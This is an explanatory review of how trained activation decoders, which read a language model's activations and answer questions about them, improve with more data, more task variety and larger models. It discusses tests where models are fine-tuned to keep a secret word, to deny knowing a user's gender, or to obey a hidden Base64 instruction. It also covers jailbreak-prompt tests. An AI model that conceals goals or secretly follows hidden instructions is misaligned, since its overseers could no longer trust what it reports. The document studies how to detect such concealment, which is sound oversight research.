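# How trained activation decoders improve with more data, more varied tasks and larger models

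## What is a trained activation decoder, and what about it can be scaled?

A trained activation decoder is a language model fine-tuned to take in a language model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. It is a tool for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. These numbers must contain whatever the model has inferred about the text so far, but a person can't understand them by looking at them.

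Older tools extract only a small part of the information in an activation. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, might distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, but researchers have to train a new probe for each new property. The logit lens gives the word that the model would favour if its computation stopped at a given layer. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, goes further by inserting an activation into a language model's processing of another prompt and having the model describe it in words. But nobody has trained the model to do this, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the inserted activation can put the model into a state unlike any that occurred in training, where its descriptions may degrade.

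In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) replaced the untrained model with a trained one. LatentQA is their name for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They built a dataset for this task with help from OpenAI's o1-preview and fine-tuned a decoder on it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on several kinds of task at once, hoping to produce a general-purpose decoder that could handle questions unlike those in its training. They call such a decoder an Activation Oracle.

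Because a decoder has to be trained, its users need to know how much data it requires, what kind, and whether a larger model would do better. Barez and colleagues warn that a decoder trained on too few examples, or on examples that are too similar, may memorise superficial matches between activations and answers instead of learning to extract information.

### One training example, from text to answer

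A decoder is a model trained to read the activations of another model, called the target. It normally starts as a copy of the target. Reading activations across model families has worked poorly so far. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained a Ministral decoder on activations from Llama 3. It got at most 20% right in any of six categories of factual question, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama decoder.

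One line in SST-2, a collection of film reviews with sentiment labels, is "contains no wit, only labored gags". The target model processes this line as it would any other text, and the training code records the activations at one layer for one or more tokens near the end. Karvonen and colleagues use layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Pan and colleagues compared several layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and chose layer 15. They suggest that the middle layers work best because they hold the richest representations of meaning.

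Next comes the decoder's prompt, which does not contain the review. It gives the layer number, then one placeholder token for each recorded activation (a question mark, in the Activation Oracle), then a question in English. With three activations from layer 18, the prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a negative review?" While the decoder processes it, the code adds the target's activations at the three placeholder positions, just after the decoder's second layer, by this formula:

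h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here v is the activation from the target model, h is the decoder's own activation at the placeholder, and h′ is the sum passed to the decoder's third layer. The bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as the activation already in place. If |h| is 10 and |v| is 200, the code shrinks v twentyfold before adding it. This norm matching lets one decoder accept activations from any layer without separate calibration, but it discards any information in the length of v.

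Pan and colleagues overwrote the decoder's own activation at its first layer. Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting it after the second layer, but the activations at the placeholder positions grew about 100,000-fold in length during training, so the team switched to adding to the decoder's activation instead.

The correct answer in this example is "Yes". A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the decoder so that the correct answer becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

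L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(aₜ | V, q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The correct answer consists of the tokens a₁ to a_T, V is the set of inserted activations, q is the question, and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. If the decoder gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. The scaling experiments use two measures. One is the held-out loss, which is this loss averaged over questions of the trained kind that the decoder has not seen. The other is accuracy on out-of-distribution evaluations, which are tests that differ in kind from the training data.

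Karvonen and colleagues freeze the original model's weights and train only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added alongside them. The same network is the target model when the adapter is off, producing the activations, and the decoder when the adapter is on, answering the question. A full training run took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B, and about 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

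### The Activation Oracle's million examples

Each training example consists of one set of activations, one question and the correct answer. The Activation Oracle's training set has 1,000,000 examples from three sources, or about 65 million tokens. Other researchers still use the recipe as published. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle trained this way to examine whether a model believes it is being evaluated.

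The smallest part is 64,000 system prompt questions from the dataset of Pan and colleagues. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation starts. In one of their illustrations, the model is told to imagine it is a pirate, the user asks what colour the sky is, and the model replies "It be blue, matey". The decoder is asked how the assistant will speak and should answer "Like a pirate". In some examples the decoder gets activations only from the user's message. The model's attention mechanism passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so these activations still contain traces of the instruction, which the decoder has to learn to find.

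Another 336,000 examples are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, 48,000 from each. The questions cover the truth of simple statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, logical consistency between two sentences, named entities and verb tense. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet word each task's question in around 20 ways, and they kept yes and no answers roughly equal in number.

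The remaining 600,000 examples come from context prediction. The decoder receives one activation, or several consecutive ones, and must predict the tokens before or after that point in the text. It predicts up to 20 tokens according to the paper's main text and up to 50 according to its appendix. Half of the passages come from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Because the text itself contains the answers, this part of the training set needs no labelling and could grow almost without limit. Anthropic's summary of the work likens its role to that of pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from raw text.

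Karvonen and colleagues report that they did not tune these mixing ratios extensively, so 60% may not be the best share for context prediction.

### What can grow

Data volume can be measured in training examples or training tokens, and examples vary in length. An example with 50 activations needs 50 placeholders, so it is longer than one with a single activation and a one-word answer. The Activation Oracle's examples average 65 tokens. The decoder in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained on 288,000 examples (4,500 steps with batches of 64) and 22.6 million tokens, or about 78 tokens per example. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) compares recipes using exactly 50 million tokens for every run.

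Task diversity is the number of kinds of question or prediction in the training data. The count depends on how finely one divides the tasks. The Activation Oracle's training data has three kinds if all yes/no classification counts as one, and nine if each of the seven classification datasets counts separately.

The variety of texts within a task is separate from task diversity. Using 600,000 unrelated passages for context prediction instead of one long book would expose the decoder to far more subjects and styles, but it would not add task diversity. The number of texts can also differ from the number of examples. Pan and colleagues count 16,732 data points in their dataset, but Karvonen and colleagues draw 64,000 training examples from it, presumably by using the same conversations with different questions and different selections of activations.

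The decoder and the target can each vary in size, meaning their number of parameters. Their sizes nearly always change together because the decoder is a copy of the target, so an 8-billion-parameter decoder reads an 8-billion-parameter target. If a larger pair does better, the cause could be a more skilful decoder or a target whose activations are easier to read. The LoRA adapter can also vary in size. Its rank, which sets how many trainable parameters it has, is 64 in the Activation Oracle and 16 in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*.

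Several of these quantities rise at once when researchers add a dataset, as the Activation Oracle's own numbers show:

| Training set | Examples | Kinds of task (counting each dataset) | Share of system prompt questions | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt questions only | 64,000 | 1 (1) | 100% | Synthetic conversations |
| With classification added | 400,000 | 2 (8) | 16% | Also reviews, factual statements and other short texts |
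| With context prediction added | 1,000,000 | 3 (9) | 6.4% | Also web pages and chatbot conversations |

The step from the first row to the second adds one kind of task, or seven, depending on how tasks are counted. It also multiplies the number of examples by 6.25, introduces a new kind of text and lengthens training. At the usual batch size of 16, one pass over the data takes 4,000 updates to the decoder's weights in the first row, 25,000 in the second and 62,500 in the third. A better score after such a step therefore has at least four possible explanations, and separating them requires another experiment that holds the number of examples fixed.

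Published recipes are even harder to compare. The decoder in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that receives activations from every layer of its target. Only 37.5% of its training examples are context prediction. Another 37.5% concern what a model has inferred about its user, and the rest involve predicting responses and reasoning steps. This decoder differs from the 8-billion-parameter Activation Oracle in four ways at once: the amount of training data, the tasks, the model size and the way activations are inserted.

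### The tests, and the problem of text inversion

A decoder can answer correctly through text inversion, which means reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that reconstruction, without using anything else the target model computed. For example, if the decoder recovers the words "no wit, only labored gags", it can call the review negative from its own knowledge of English, and its answer doesn't show how the target model interpreted the line. An ordinary language model given the input text could do as well. To make this shortcut harder in training, Karvonen and colleagues supply only a single activation in two thirds of their classification examples, since a full sequence reveals much more of the wording.

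In four of their tests, the decoder has to report information that the input text does not state. In each, they train the decoder only on activations from the original model, then apply it to a copy of that model that has been fine-tuned further.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced the Taboo setup, named after the board game, in which a model learns to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The test uses 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, each with its own word, such as "moon" or "cloud". The target model reads a prompt demanding that it reveal the word, and the decoder gets the model's activations and a question asking what the word is. The word isn't in the prompt or the fine-tuning data, so reconstructing the input perfectly would not help.

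User Gender and Secret Side Constraint come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). For User Gender, fine-tuning trains a model to answer as though its user were always of one gender and to deny knowing that gender. The prompt is a question about what gender the model has on file, and it gives no clue to the answer. A guess is right half the time because there are only two possible answers, whereas a guess at a Taboo word is almost never right.

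In Secret Side Constraint, a version of Llama 3.3 70B has learned to obey a hidden instruction without disclosing it. The instruction appears in the prompt only in Base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. A decoder could answer if it reconstructed that string and could convert Base64 itself, so this test is less secure against text inversion than the other three.

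PersonaQA tests whether a decoder can recover facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. Li and colleagues devised it, and Karvonen and colleagues built their own version because the original data were not public. They invented 100 people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and fine-tuned models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. The target model then reads only "My name is" and a name, and the decoder has to answer a question about that person, such as what their favourite food is. Because a name alone can suggest an answer, they shuffled the attributes among the people. The shuffle changed Ahmed Hassan's country from Egypt to Italy and his favourite food from koshari to jollof rice, so a decoder that recovered only his name and guessed his country from it would wrongly answer Egypt.

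The remaining test uses seven classification datasets that were not used in training. The questions are about which language a sentence is in, which topic a news item belongs to, whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, whether a headline is about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China (one dataset for each), and whether a historical figure is male. Each dataset contributes 250 texts with three sampled questions per text, and the decoder sees a single activation from near the end. The answers are mostly in the text, so text inversion remains possible in principle. Karvonen and colleagues also count these datasets as out-of-distribution, but they differ less from the training data than the other tests do, because a third of the full training mixture consists of yes/no questions of the same form. Karvonen and colleagues expect a decoder trained only on system prompt questions to do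 worse on this test because it has had no practice with classification.

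## How does performance change as the training set grows?

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size most directly, by training their decoder on a quarter, half and all of the LatentQA dataset. Held-out loss was lower with more data, and they conclude that collecting more data is a scalable way to improve decoders. But they tried only three sizes, and shrinking the dataset changed more than the number of examples.

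### A quarter, a half and all of LatentQA

Each data point in LatentQA begins with a control, which is text at the front of the prompt that changes how the model responds. A control can be a goal, which is an instruction such as "Make your next sentence contain alliteration", a persona to imitate, or an extractive control, which gives information to draw on. For each kind, o1-preview wrote several thousand controls, expanded each one into a dialogue, and then wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. Some questions are about what the control was, and others are about what follows from it.

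Pan and colleagues made the smaller datasets by sampling a quarter or a half of the controls of each kind. The subset counts below are rounded fractions of the full counts.

| Kind of control | Quarter | Half | Full dataset | Share of full dataset | Share of evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1,167 | 2,335 | 4,670 | 28% | About a third |
| Personas | 840 | 1,680 | 3,359 | 20% | About a third |
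| Extractive questions | 2,176 | 4,351 | 8,703 | 52% | About a third |
| Total | 4,183 | 8,366 | 16,732 | 100% | 500 controls |

The evaluation set was built by the same procedure, and removing any control that also appeared in the training data left 500. The decoder is therefore tested on new instructions, but the kinds of instruction and the style of the questions are similar to those in training. Goals and personas make up about two thirds of the evaluation set but less than half of the training data. If extra data helps most where data is scarce, this difference makes the benefit look somewhat larger than it would on a sample with the training proportions.

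Pan and colleagues plot three curves of loss against training steps, on a vertical axis marked at 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, so quadrupling the data changed the loss by roughly 0.1 at most. The decoder gives each correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of 33% at a loss of 1.10 and 37% at a loss of 1.00. This difference compounds over a long answer, so a decoder whose loss is 0.1 lower gives a correct ten-token answer 2.7 times the probability.

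The decoder trained on the quarter-sized dataset had fewer examples and also fewer distinct instructions, about 4,200 instead of 16,700. All three kinds of control were still present, so task diversity stayed the same, but the variety of texts within each kind fell by three quarters. Either the smaller number of examples or the reduced variety could account for the higher loss. Keeping the 4,200 instructions and writing four times as many questions about each would help separate the two explanations. If that closed the gap, the number of examples would explain the higher loss. If it made little difference, decoders would need more distinct instructions, which take more work to produce because each needs a new dialogue.

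The experiment also compares fresh examples with repeated ones at equal lengths of training. The three curves are plotted against training steps, and the training procedure was the same for each, so at any given step the three decoders had processed equally many examples. But the decoder with the quarter-sized dataset had gone through its data four times as often as the one with the full dataset. A repeated example still helps somewhat, especially if it returns with a different question or different activations. After enough repetition, however, a model starts to memorise answers, and its loss on new questions stops falling or begins to rise. Context prediction largely avoids this problem, but datasets of written questions and answers run out much sooner.

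It's also unclear how much the lower loss improved performance on practical tasks. Pan and colleagues compared loss with accuracy at identifying hidden system prompts, but they varied the size of the model rather than the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how many more system prompts a decoder would identify if its training data doubled.

### Why three points cannot test a scaling law

Researchers often describe the effect of data on a language model with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of training examples. The usual form is:

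L(N) = E + A · N^(−a)

Here N is the number of examples and L(N) is the loss after training on them. E is the floor, the loss the decoder would approach with unlimited data. It is above zero because an activation doesn't determine the exact wording of the answer. For example, "Like a pirate" and "In pirate slang" might both be right, and the decoder can't predict which one o1-preview wrote. A sets the size of the gap between the loss and the floor, and the exponent a sets how quickly the gap closes. Each doubling of the data halves the gap if a is 1 and removes 29% of it if a is 0.5.

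The formula has three unknowns, E, A and a. The LatentQA experiment supplies three losses, at N, 2N and 4N examples. The formula gives these two drops between them:

L(N) − L(2N) = A · N^(−a) · (1 − 2^(−a))

L(2N) − L(4N) = 2^(−a) · A · N^(−a) · (1 − 2^(−a))

Dividing the upper line by the lower one leaves only 2^a, so the ratio of the two drops gives the exponent. If the formula holds, each later doubling divides the drop by 2^a again, so the remaining drops add up to the latest drop divided by (2^a − 1). Subtracting that total from the latest loss gives the floor, and any one of the three losses then gives A.

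Suppose the losses were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.84 (invented numbers, like those in the table below). The drops are 0.10 and 0.06, so 2^a is 1.67 and a is about 0.74. The remaining drops add up to 0.06 / 0.67, or 0.09, so the floor is 0.75. If the last loss were 0.85 instead, the floor would be 0.80.

| Invented losses at N, 2N and 4N | Ratio of drops | Exponent a | Floor E | Predicted loss at 8N | Predicted loss at N/2 |
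|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.84 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.804 | 1.167 |
| 1.00, 0.90, 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.825 | 1.200 |

A change of 0.01 in one measurement has moved the floor by 0.05. Two training runs on the same data could plausibly differ by 0.01 just because the examples were in a different random order. If the floor is 0.75, a team could bring the loss down to 0.80 by slightly more than doubling the full dataset, but if the floor is 0.80, no amount of data would be enough.

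Both rows fit the formula perfectly, but so would any three losses that fall twice and fall less the second time, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. Testing it requires at least a fourth dataset size, and the easiest choice would be an eighth of LatentQA, or about 2,100 data points. The loss predicted by the formula could then be compared with the measured loss. Repeating each run a few times would show how much of any discrepancy was due to chance. The Activation Oracle's results can't provide this test, because Karvonen and colleagues also added a new kind of task when they went from 400,000 examples to 1,000,000.

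### From 9 million to 144 million tokens of web text

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) varied the volume of unlabelled text while keeping the training task the same. Its system adds an encoder between the target model and the decoder. The encoder compares each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, then keeps the 16 that score highest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder receives only those 16 concepts for each token, so a person can inspect all the information it had.

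The encoder and decoder train together on a form of context prediction, using 48-token passages from FineWeb. The target model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, processes the first 32 tokens of each passage. The encoder compresses the activations from the last 16 of these, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. Huang and colleagues did separate training runs with 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. They count the tokens that pass through the encoder, 16 per passage, so these runs cover about 1.1 million to 9 million passages. The Activation Oracle's 65 million tokens include every token in each training example, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

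Two scores measure the quality of the concepts. For the interpretability score, a language model describes a concept based on passages where the concept is highly active. A second model then uses the description to predict how active the concept will be in new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, averaged over 400 randomly chosen concepts. The coverage score measures whether at least one concept can distinguish, for example, married users from divorced ones.

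With the original training method, the interpretability score levelled off between 36 and 72 million tokens, and coverage fell. Many concepts stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token, and nearly a third were inactive by the end of the 72-million-token run. Huang and colleagues then added a term to the loss that pulls inactive concepts towards the activations they come closest to matching. This kept over 90% of concepts in use at 72 million tokens, and both scores rose with data until they began to flatten somewhere past 100 million. The earlier plateau came from a fault in the training method rather than a limit to the benefit of data.

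To investigate the remaining plateau, Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same text. A sparse autoencoder also compresses an activation into a few active concepts, but it is usually trained to rebuild the activation. Below 36 million tokens, the predictive encoder produced better concepts than these autoencoders. With more data, autoencoders that kept 50 active concepts overtook it, largely because the encoder's scores had flattened. The team also trained autoencoders to preserve the target's predictions instead of its activations. Their scores flattened too, at around 72 million tokens, and their coverage declined. Since the text was the same throughout, this is fairly good evidence that the training objective caused the plateau. The team suggests that predicting tokens may be too easy, so the encoder soon has little left to learn.

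These scores measure only the concepts. To test the decoder's answers, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each decoder on SynthSys, a set of conversations in which the target has made an assumption about its user, with questions about that assumption. They used the same fine-tuning data, covering 78 user attributes, for every amount of web text. They then tested the decoders on questions about gender and age, which they had held out of the fine-tuning data. With little web text, the decoder did poorly compared with an ordinary decoder that received the full activations. From 36 million tokens onwards, the two were about equal.

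Part of the improvement came from better compression by the encoder. Huang and colleagues repeated the test without the encoder, feeding the full activations to a decoder that had trained only on the encoder's concepts. Removing the encoder raised accuracy at 18 million tokens, which suggests that the encoder was still discarding useful information, but lowered it at 36 and 72 million. Without the encoder, accuracy levelled off after 18 million tokens. An Activation Oracle has no such encoder, so it might gain less from extra web text than these curves suggest.

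Three harder tests used decoders trained on 9, 18, 36 and 72 million tokens:

- **Jailbreaks.** The target reads a prompt that tricks it into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder has to say what the assistant is thinking about. The prompts combine 50 harmful actions with three disguises. The decoder mentioned the harmful action more often as the volume of web text grew. For the most complicated disguise, a word game between three storytellers, it began to do so only at around 72 million tokens.
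- **Secret hints.** The target receives a question about a large prime number, along with a "top-secret shortcut" that contains the answer. The decoder has to report whether the target is using a shortcut. Restricted to 16 concepts, it had no real success until 72 million tokens.
- **Injected concepts.** The researchers add a direction for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to the target's activations while it reads "Hi." The decoder has to name the concept. With 16 concepts per token it improved with more web text and eventually matched the version without the encoder.

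In the secret-hint test, the decoder also improved with data when it received the full activations, so better compression can't be the whole explanation. The sudden successes at 72 million tokens are harder to interpret. Each comes from a single run, the largest in its series, and a language model judged whether the answers counted as successes. A decoder that improves gradually can appear to improve suddenly if only sufficiently specific answers count. In the jailbreak test, Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and disguise.

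The main tests used the 72-million-token system because its concepts scored best before the plateau, so there are no answers from the 144-million-token run to compare. The decoder's answers may or may not stop improving at about the same amount of data as the concepts.

### Gains early in a training run

Testing a decoder at intervals during a single run is another way to study the effect of data volume. Bauer and colleagues observed that most of the improvement on their evaluations came in the first 10% of training. They offer this as practical advice that someone testing whether a new training task helps can usually stop early, and don't present it as a measured curve.

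They equate the 10% with about 200,000 tokens, but the runs in their main comparisons used 50 million, and a tenth of that is 5 million. At the Activation Oracle's average of 65 tokens per example, 200,000 tokens would be about 3,000 examples and 5 million would be about 77,000. The smaller number may come from shorter exploratory runs, or it may be a mistake. Their remark supports the claim that gains come early in training, but not any particular number of examples.

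Part of the early improvement may also have little to do with reading activations. A new decoder has to learn that the placeholder positions now hold activations from another model and that it should answer the question in the expected form. It might learn this quickly and score higher on nearly every test, while its ability to extract more difficult information develops slowly. Bauer and colleagues expect more training to help, and they describe their decoders as slightly undertrained compared with the original Activation Oracle. They also think more conversational data, of more kinds, could improve the decoders, but they warn that answers do not always improve as the loss falls.

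A decoder taken partway through a training run will tend to do worse than one that completed a shorter run on the same number of examples. Training schedules commonly make smaller and smaller changes to the weights towards the end, which usually improves the final model, and the decoder taken partway has missed that stage. Avoiding this problem is one advantage of the separate runs in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

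The distinction between training for longer and training on more data also applies to natural language autoencoders, a related method that needs no written questions. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make the reconstruction more accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptions became more informative over training. That improvement happened within a run, so it doesn't show what a larger collection of text would add.

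Stopping training early can also make a comparison between two designs misleading. Bauer and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes was already stable at 50 million tokens, but earlier rankings may not be. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the standard design, which receives the activation from a single token, with a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Early in training, the 12-token version was worse at finding the secret word in the Taboo test. Later, the two designs showed no clear difference on that test, and the 12-token version was better at identifying historical periods.

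## What happens when more kinds of training task are added?

Karvonen and colleagues tested the effect of adding tasks by building up the Activation Oracle's training set in steps. They gave the same tests to an untrained model, a decoder trained only on system prompt questions, one with classification added, and one with context prediction added as well. The decoder trained on the full mixture scored best in ten of twelve comparisons. In the other two, chance could explain its gap from the best score. But the gains varied a lot between models and tests, and in some cases a different choice of activations or learning rate changed the score as much as adding tasks did.

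### Twelve comparisons on four models

Each comparison involves one target model and one test. All four models took PersonaQA and the held-out classification test. The secret-keeping tests cover fewer models because, as Anthropic explains, each one requires fine-tuning a model to keep a secret. The tests that Karvonen and colleagues describe add up to twelve:

| Target model | PersonaQA | Held-out classification | Secret-keeping tests |
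|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | Taboo |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Yes | Yes | Taboo, User Gender |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Secret Side Constraint |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Yes | Yes | None |

If the three training sets were equally good, the full mixture would come first in about four of the twelve comparisons by chance. It came first in ten, which is far more, but the comparisons are not independent. On Gemma, for example, the same full-mixture decoder is evaluated on four tests, so one unusually successful training run could put it first on all four.

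The kinds of task are also always added in the same order, so the results show what context prediction adds to a decoder already trained on the other two, but not what it would add to system prompt questions alone. Each step also increases both the variety and the amount of training data, so the results don't separate their effects. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the claim by Karvonen and colleagues that adding datasets brings consistent improvements.

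The held-out classification test is the least surprising of the successes. The untrained model scored close to chance, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the prompt format rather than a basic inability. As they expected, the decoder trained on the full mixture beat the one trained only on system prompt questions. Some of the mixture's training questions are close to the test questions. In one training dataset, the decoder has to say whether a text is about a man or a woman, and in one test dataset, whether a historical figure is male. The same practice may help on the User Gender test, where the decoder has to answer "Male" or "Female".

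### PersonaQA improved on three models out of four

In PersonaQA, the decoder has to recover invented facts about a person when the target model has read only the person's name. On the three open-weight models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from about 5% with no training to about 14% with the full mixture. With 100 people and six attributes each, that is an increase from about 30 to about 84 correct facts out of 600.

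The 5% is probably little more than guessing. Karvonen and colleagues mention that often only three to five of the 100 people share a given attribute value, so a decoder that always named the same common food would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. The 14% is therefore a real improvement, although the decoder still gets six questions in seven wrong. (How many it could get right is unclear, since the facts may not all be present in the activations.)

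The gains were especially large on Qwen3-8B, where the decoder trained only on system prompt questions did poorly on both PersonaQA and Taboo. Adding classification helped, and adding context prediction helped more.

The decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5, however, got about 35% of the open-ended questions right with every training set, and the differences were within error. Training it on 64,000 system prompt questions worked about as well as training it on a million examples of three kinds.

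Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have learned the invented facts differently, or that differences in how its decoders were trained may explain the result. The Haiku decoders were trained by updating all their weights instead of a LoRA adapter, received activations from only one middle layer, and predicted only earlier text in the context prediction task.

When Karvonen and colleagues turned the PersonaQA questions into yes/no questions, the decoder trained on the full mixture clearly beat the one trained only on system prompt questions on all four models, including Haiku. But this version favours a decoder with practice at yes/no questions, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from reading activations better. The numbers are also in some doubt, because a LessWrong post, *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, reports yes/no scores that do not match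 the 69% baseline from Karvonen and colleagues, and its author suspects a bug.

### How much did variety help in finding secrets?

Karvonen and colleagues compared their decoders with methods from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Some of these are white-box methods, which use the target model's internal activations and which researchers tuned by hand for each test. The best white-box methods were based on the logit lens for Taboo and Secret Side Constraint, and on sparse autoencoders for User Gender.

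The decoder trained only on system prompt questions already scored within the standard error of the best white-box method on all three tests. On Taboo, however, that white-box method found only 4% of the secret words. The narrowly trained decoder found 4.4%, and the decoder trained on the full mixture found 21%.

| Test and activations supplied | System prompt questions only | Full mixture | Best white-box method |
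|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo, full sequence | 4.4% | 21% | 4% |
| Taboo, one activation | 21.6% | Above 21% | |
| User Gender, full sequence | 91% at its best learning rate | 97% | Within error of the narrow decoder |
| Secret Side Constraint, full sequence | Within error of 52% | 59% | 52% |

The narrow decoder's score on Taboo rose from 4.4% to 21.6% when Karvonen and colleagues gave it only the activation from the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, instead of activations from the full sequence. Without any additional training, it matched the score that the decoder trained on the full mixture achieved with the full sequence.

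The token's position probably explains the improvement. The target has just processed "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and is about to generate its response, so the secret word is likely to influence its activations at that point. Most activations from the demand itself may contain no trace of the word, and the decoder has to find the useful one. The extra tasks could help teach it to do this, since half of the context prediction examples supply a run of consecutive activations and so give the decoder a lot of practice with sequences.

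The extra tasks may still help when the decoder receives a single activation. Karvonen and colleagues report that the decoder trained on their full mixture also did noticeably better on Taboo with one activation than with the full sequence, so the narrow decoder may not have matched it when both received the same input. Their narrow decoder also differs slightly from the original LatentQA decoder. Pan and colleagues trained the original only on full sequences, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used windows of one to three activations in half of the system prompt examples, so the original might have handled a single activation less well.

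On User Gender, Secret Side Constraint and PersonaQA, the full sequence did better than one activation. On User Gender, the last ten activations did slightly better than the full sequence, scoring 99.5% compared with 97.0%. A researcher looking for an unknown secret can't check the decoder's answers, and so can't tell which selection of activations works best. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the full sequence as a default, and with that default the full mixture has a large advantage on Taboo.

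Finding a Taboo word may also require relatively little training of the decoder. In the LessWrong post, trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's activations, replaced the LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B. The vectors have about 300,000 trainable numbers, compared with about 175 million in the adapter. With nearly the same training mixture, they came close to the usual Activation Oracle on Taboo but did considerably worse on PersonaQA. This suggests that the model before decoder training already has much of the ability needed for Taboo, and that PersonaQA depends more on training. The results are preliminary, and the Taboo test supplied only the activation at the start of the reply.

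### More variety made training less sensitive to the learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each update moves a decoder's weights. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates on Gemma, from 0.000001 to 0.0003, training on either system prompt questions alone or the full mixture. The full mixture gave fairly stable test scores at every rate except the highest, where its training loss was also much higher. Scores fluctuated more for the decoder trained only on system prompt questions, especially on User Gender, where its best learning rate gave 91%, its second best gave 65%, and guessing would give 50%.

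How much the extra tasks appear to help therefore depends on the learning rate. The decoder trained on the full mixture scores 97% on User Gender, which is 6 percentage points above the narrow decoder's score at its best learning rate and 32 points above its score at the second-best rate. Testing the narrow decoder only at the second-best rate would have made varied training seem essential for this test.

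Karvonen and colleagues settled on a learning rate of 0.00001 for all their open-weight decoders. The best rate may depend on the length of training, so using the same one for every training set may not give a fair comparison. One pass through the full mixture takes nearly 16 times as many updates as one pass through the system prompt questions, and a rate that suits the longer run may leave the decoder undertrained after the shorter one. If so, a higher rate or repeated passes would improve the decoder trained only on system prompt questions, without adding new kinds of task.

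Tuning the learning rate separately for each training set would give a better comparison. The tuning should use different questions from the final tests, because the best of six scores on one test is likely to be partly due to luck. Karvonen and colleagues did this for Haiku, choosing the rate using questions of the same kinds as in training and other tests that they don't report.

The Haiku decoders were more sensitive to the learning rate than the others. Some changes in the rate improved answers to yes/no questions but worsened answers to open-ended ones, or the reverse. Karvonen and colleagues attribute Haiku's rather low classification scores to their chosen rate, which was not the best for that test. They say their basic conclusions would have held at other rates. Still, the stability they found on Gemma may not extend to every way of training a decoder.

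They didn't report a similar sweep for Qwen3-8B, where adding tasks helped most, so an unsuitable learning rate could explain some of the narrow decoder's poor performance there. It may not explain all of it, because the gains on Qwen were large, but the gap between 91% and 65% on Gemma shows how much the rate can matter.

Stability is useful even if a well-tuned narrow decoder can match a broader one. A team looking for unknown secrets can't check which learning rate produced the most truthful decoder, so it is safer with a training set that works at most rates. Bauer and colleagues warn that changing the learning rate or the LoRA settings can destabilise training. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 throughout their main comparisons and repeated runs with different random seeds where they had enough computing power, which helps to distinguish a real improvement from a lucky run.

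### Questions about sparse autoencoder features

Adding a new kind of task doesn't always help. Karvonen and colleagues tried to teach the decoder about the features of sparse autoencoders. These features are the directions into which a sparse autoencoder separates activations, and they often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sports stadiums.

They trained autoencoders on three layers of Qwen3-8B, each with 65,000 features. For each of the first 20,000 features in each layer, they generated a description and had GPT-5 mini judge how well it identified the texts that activate the feature. About 15,000 descriptions per layer scored above 80%. They then wrote four yes/no questions for each of these 45,000 features, giving 180,000 training examples. For the stadium feature, they might ask whether it is related to sports, stadiums, libraries or hospitals. The decoder received the feature's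 direction in place of an activation.

In a second task, the decoder had to produce the five texts that activate a feature most strongly. This task used 60,000 features from each autoencoder and required no descriptions.

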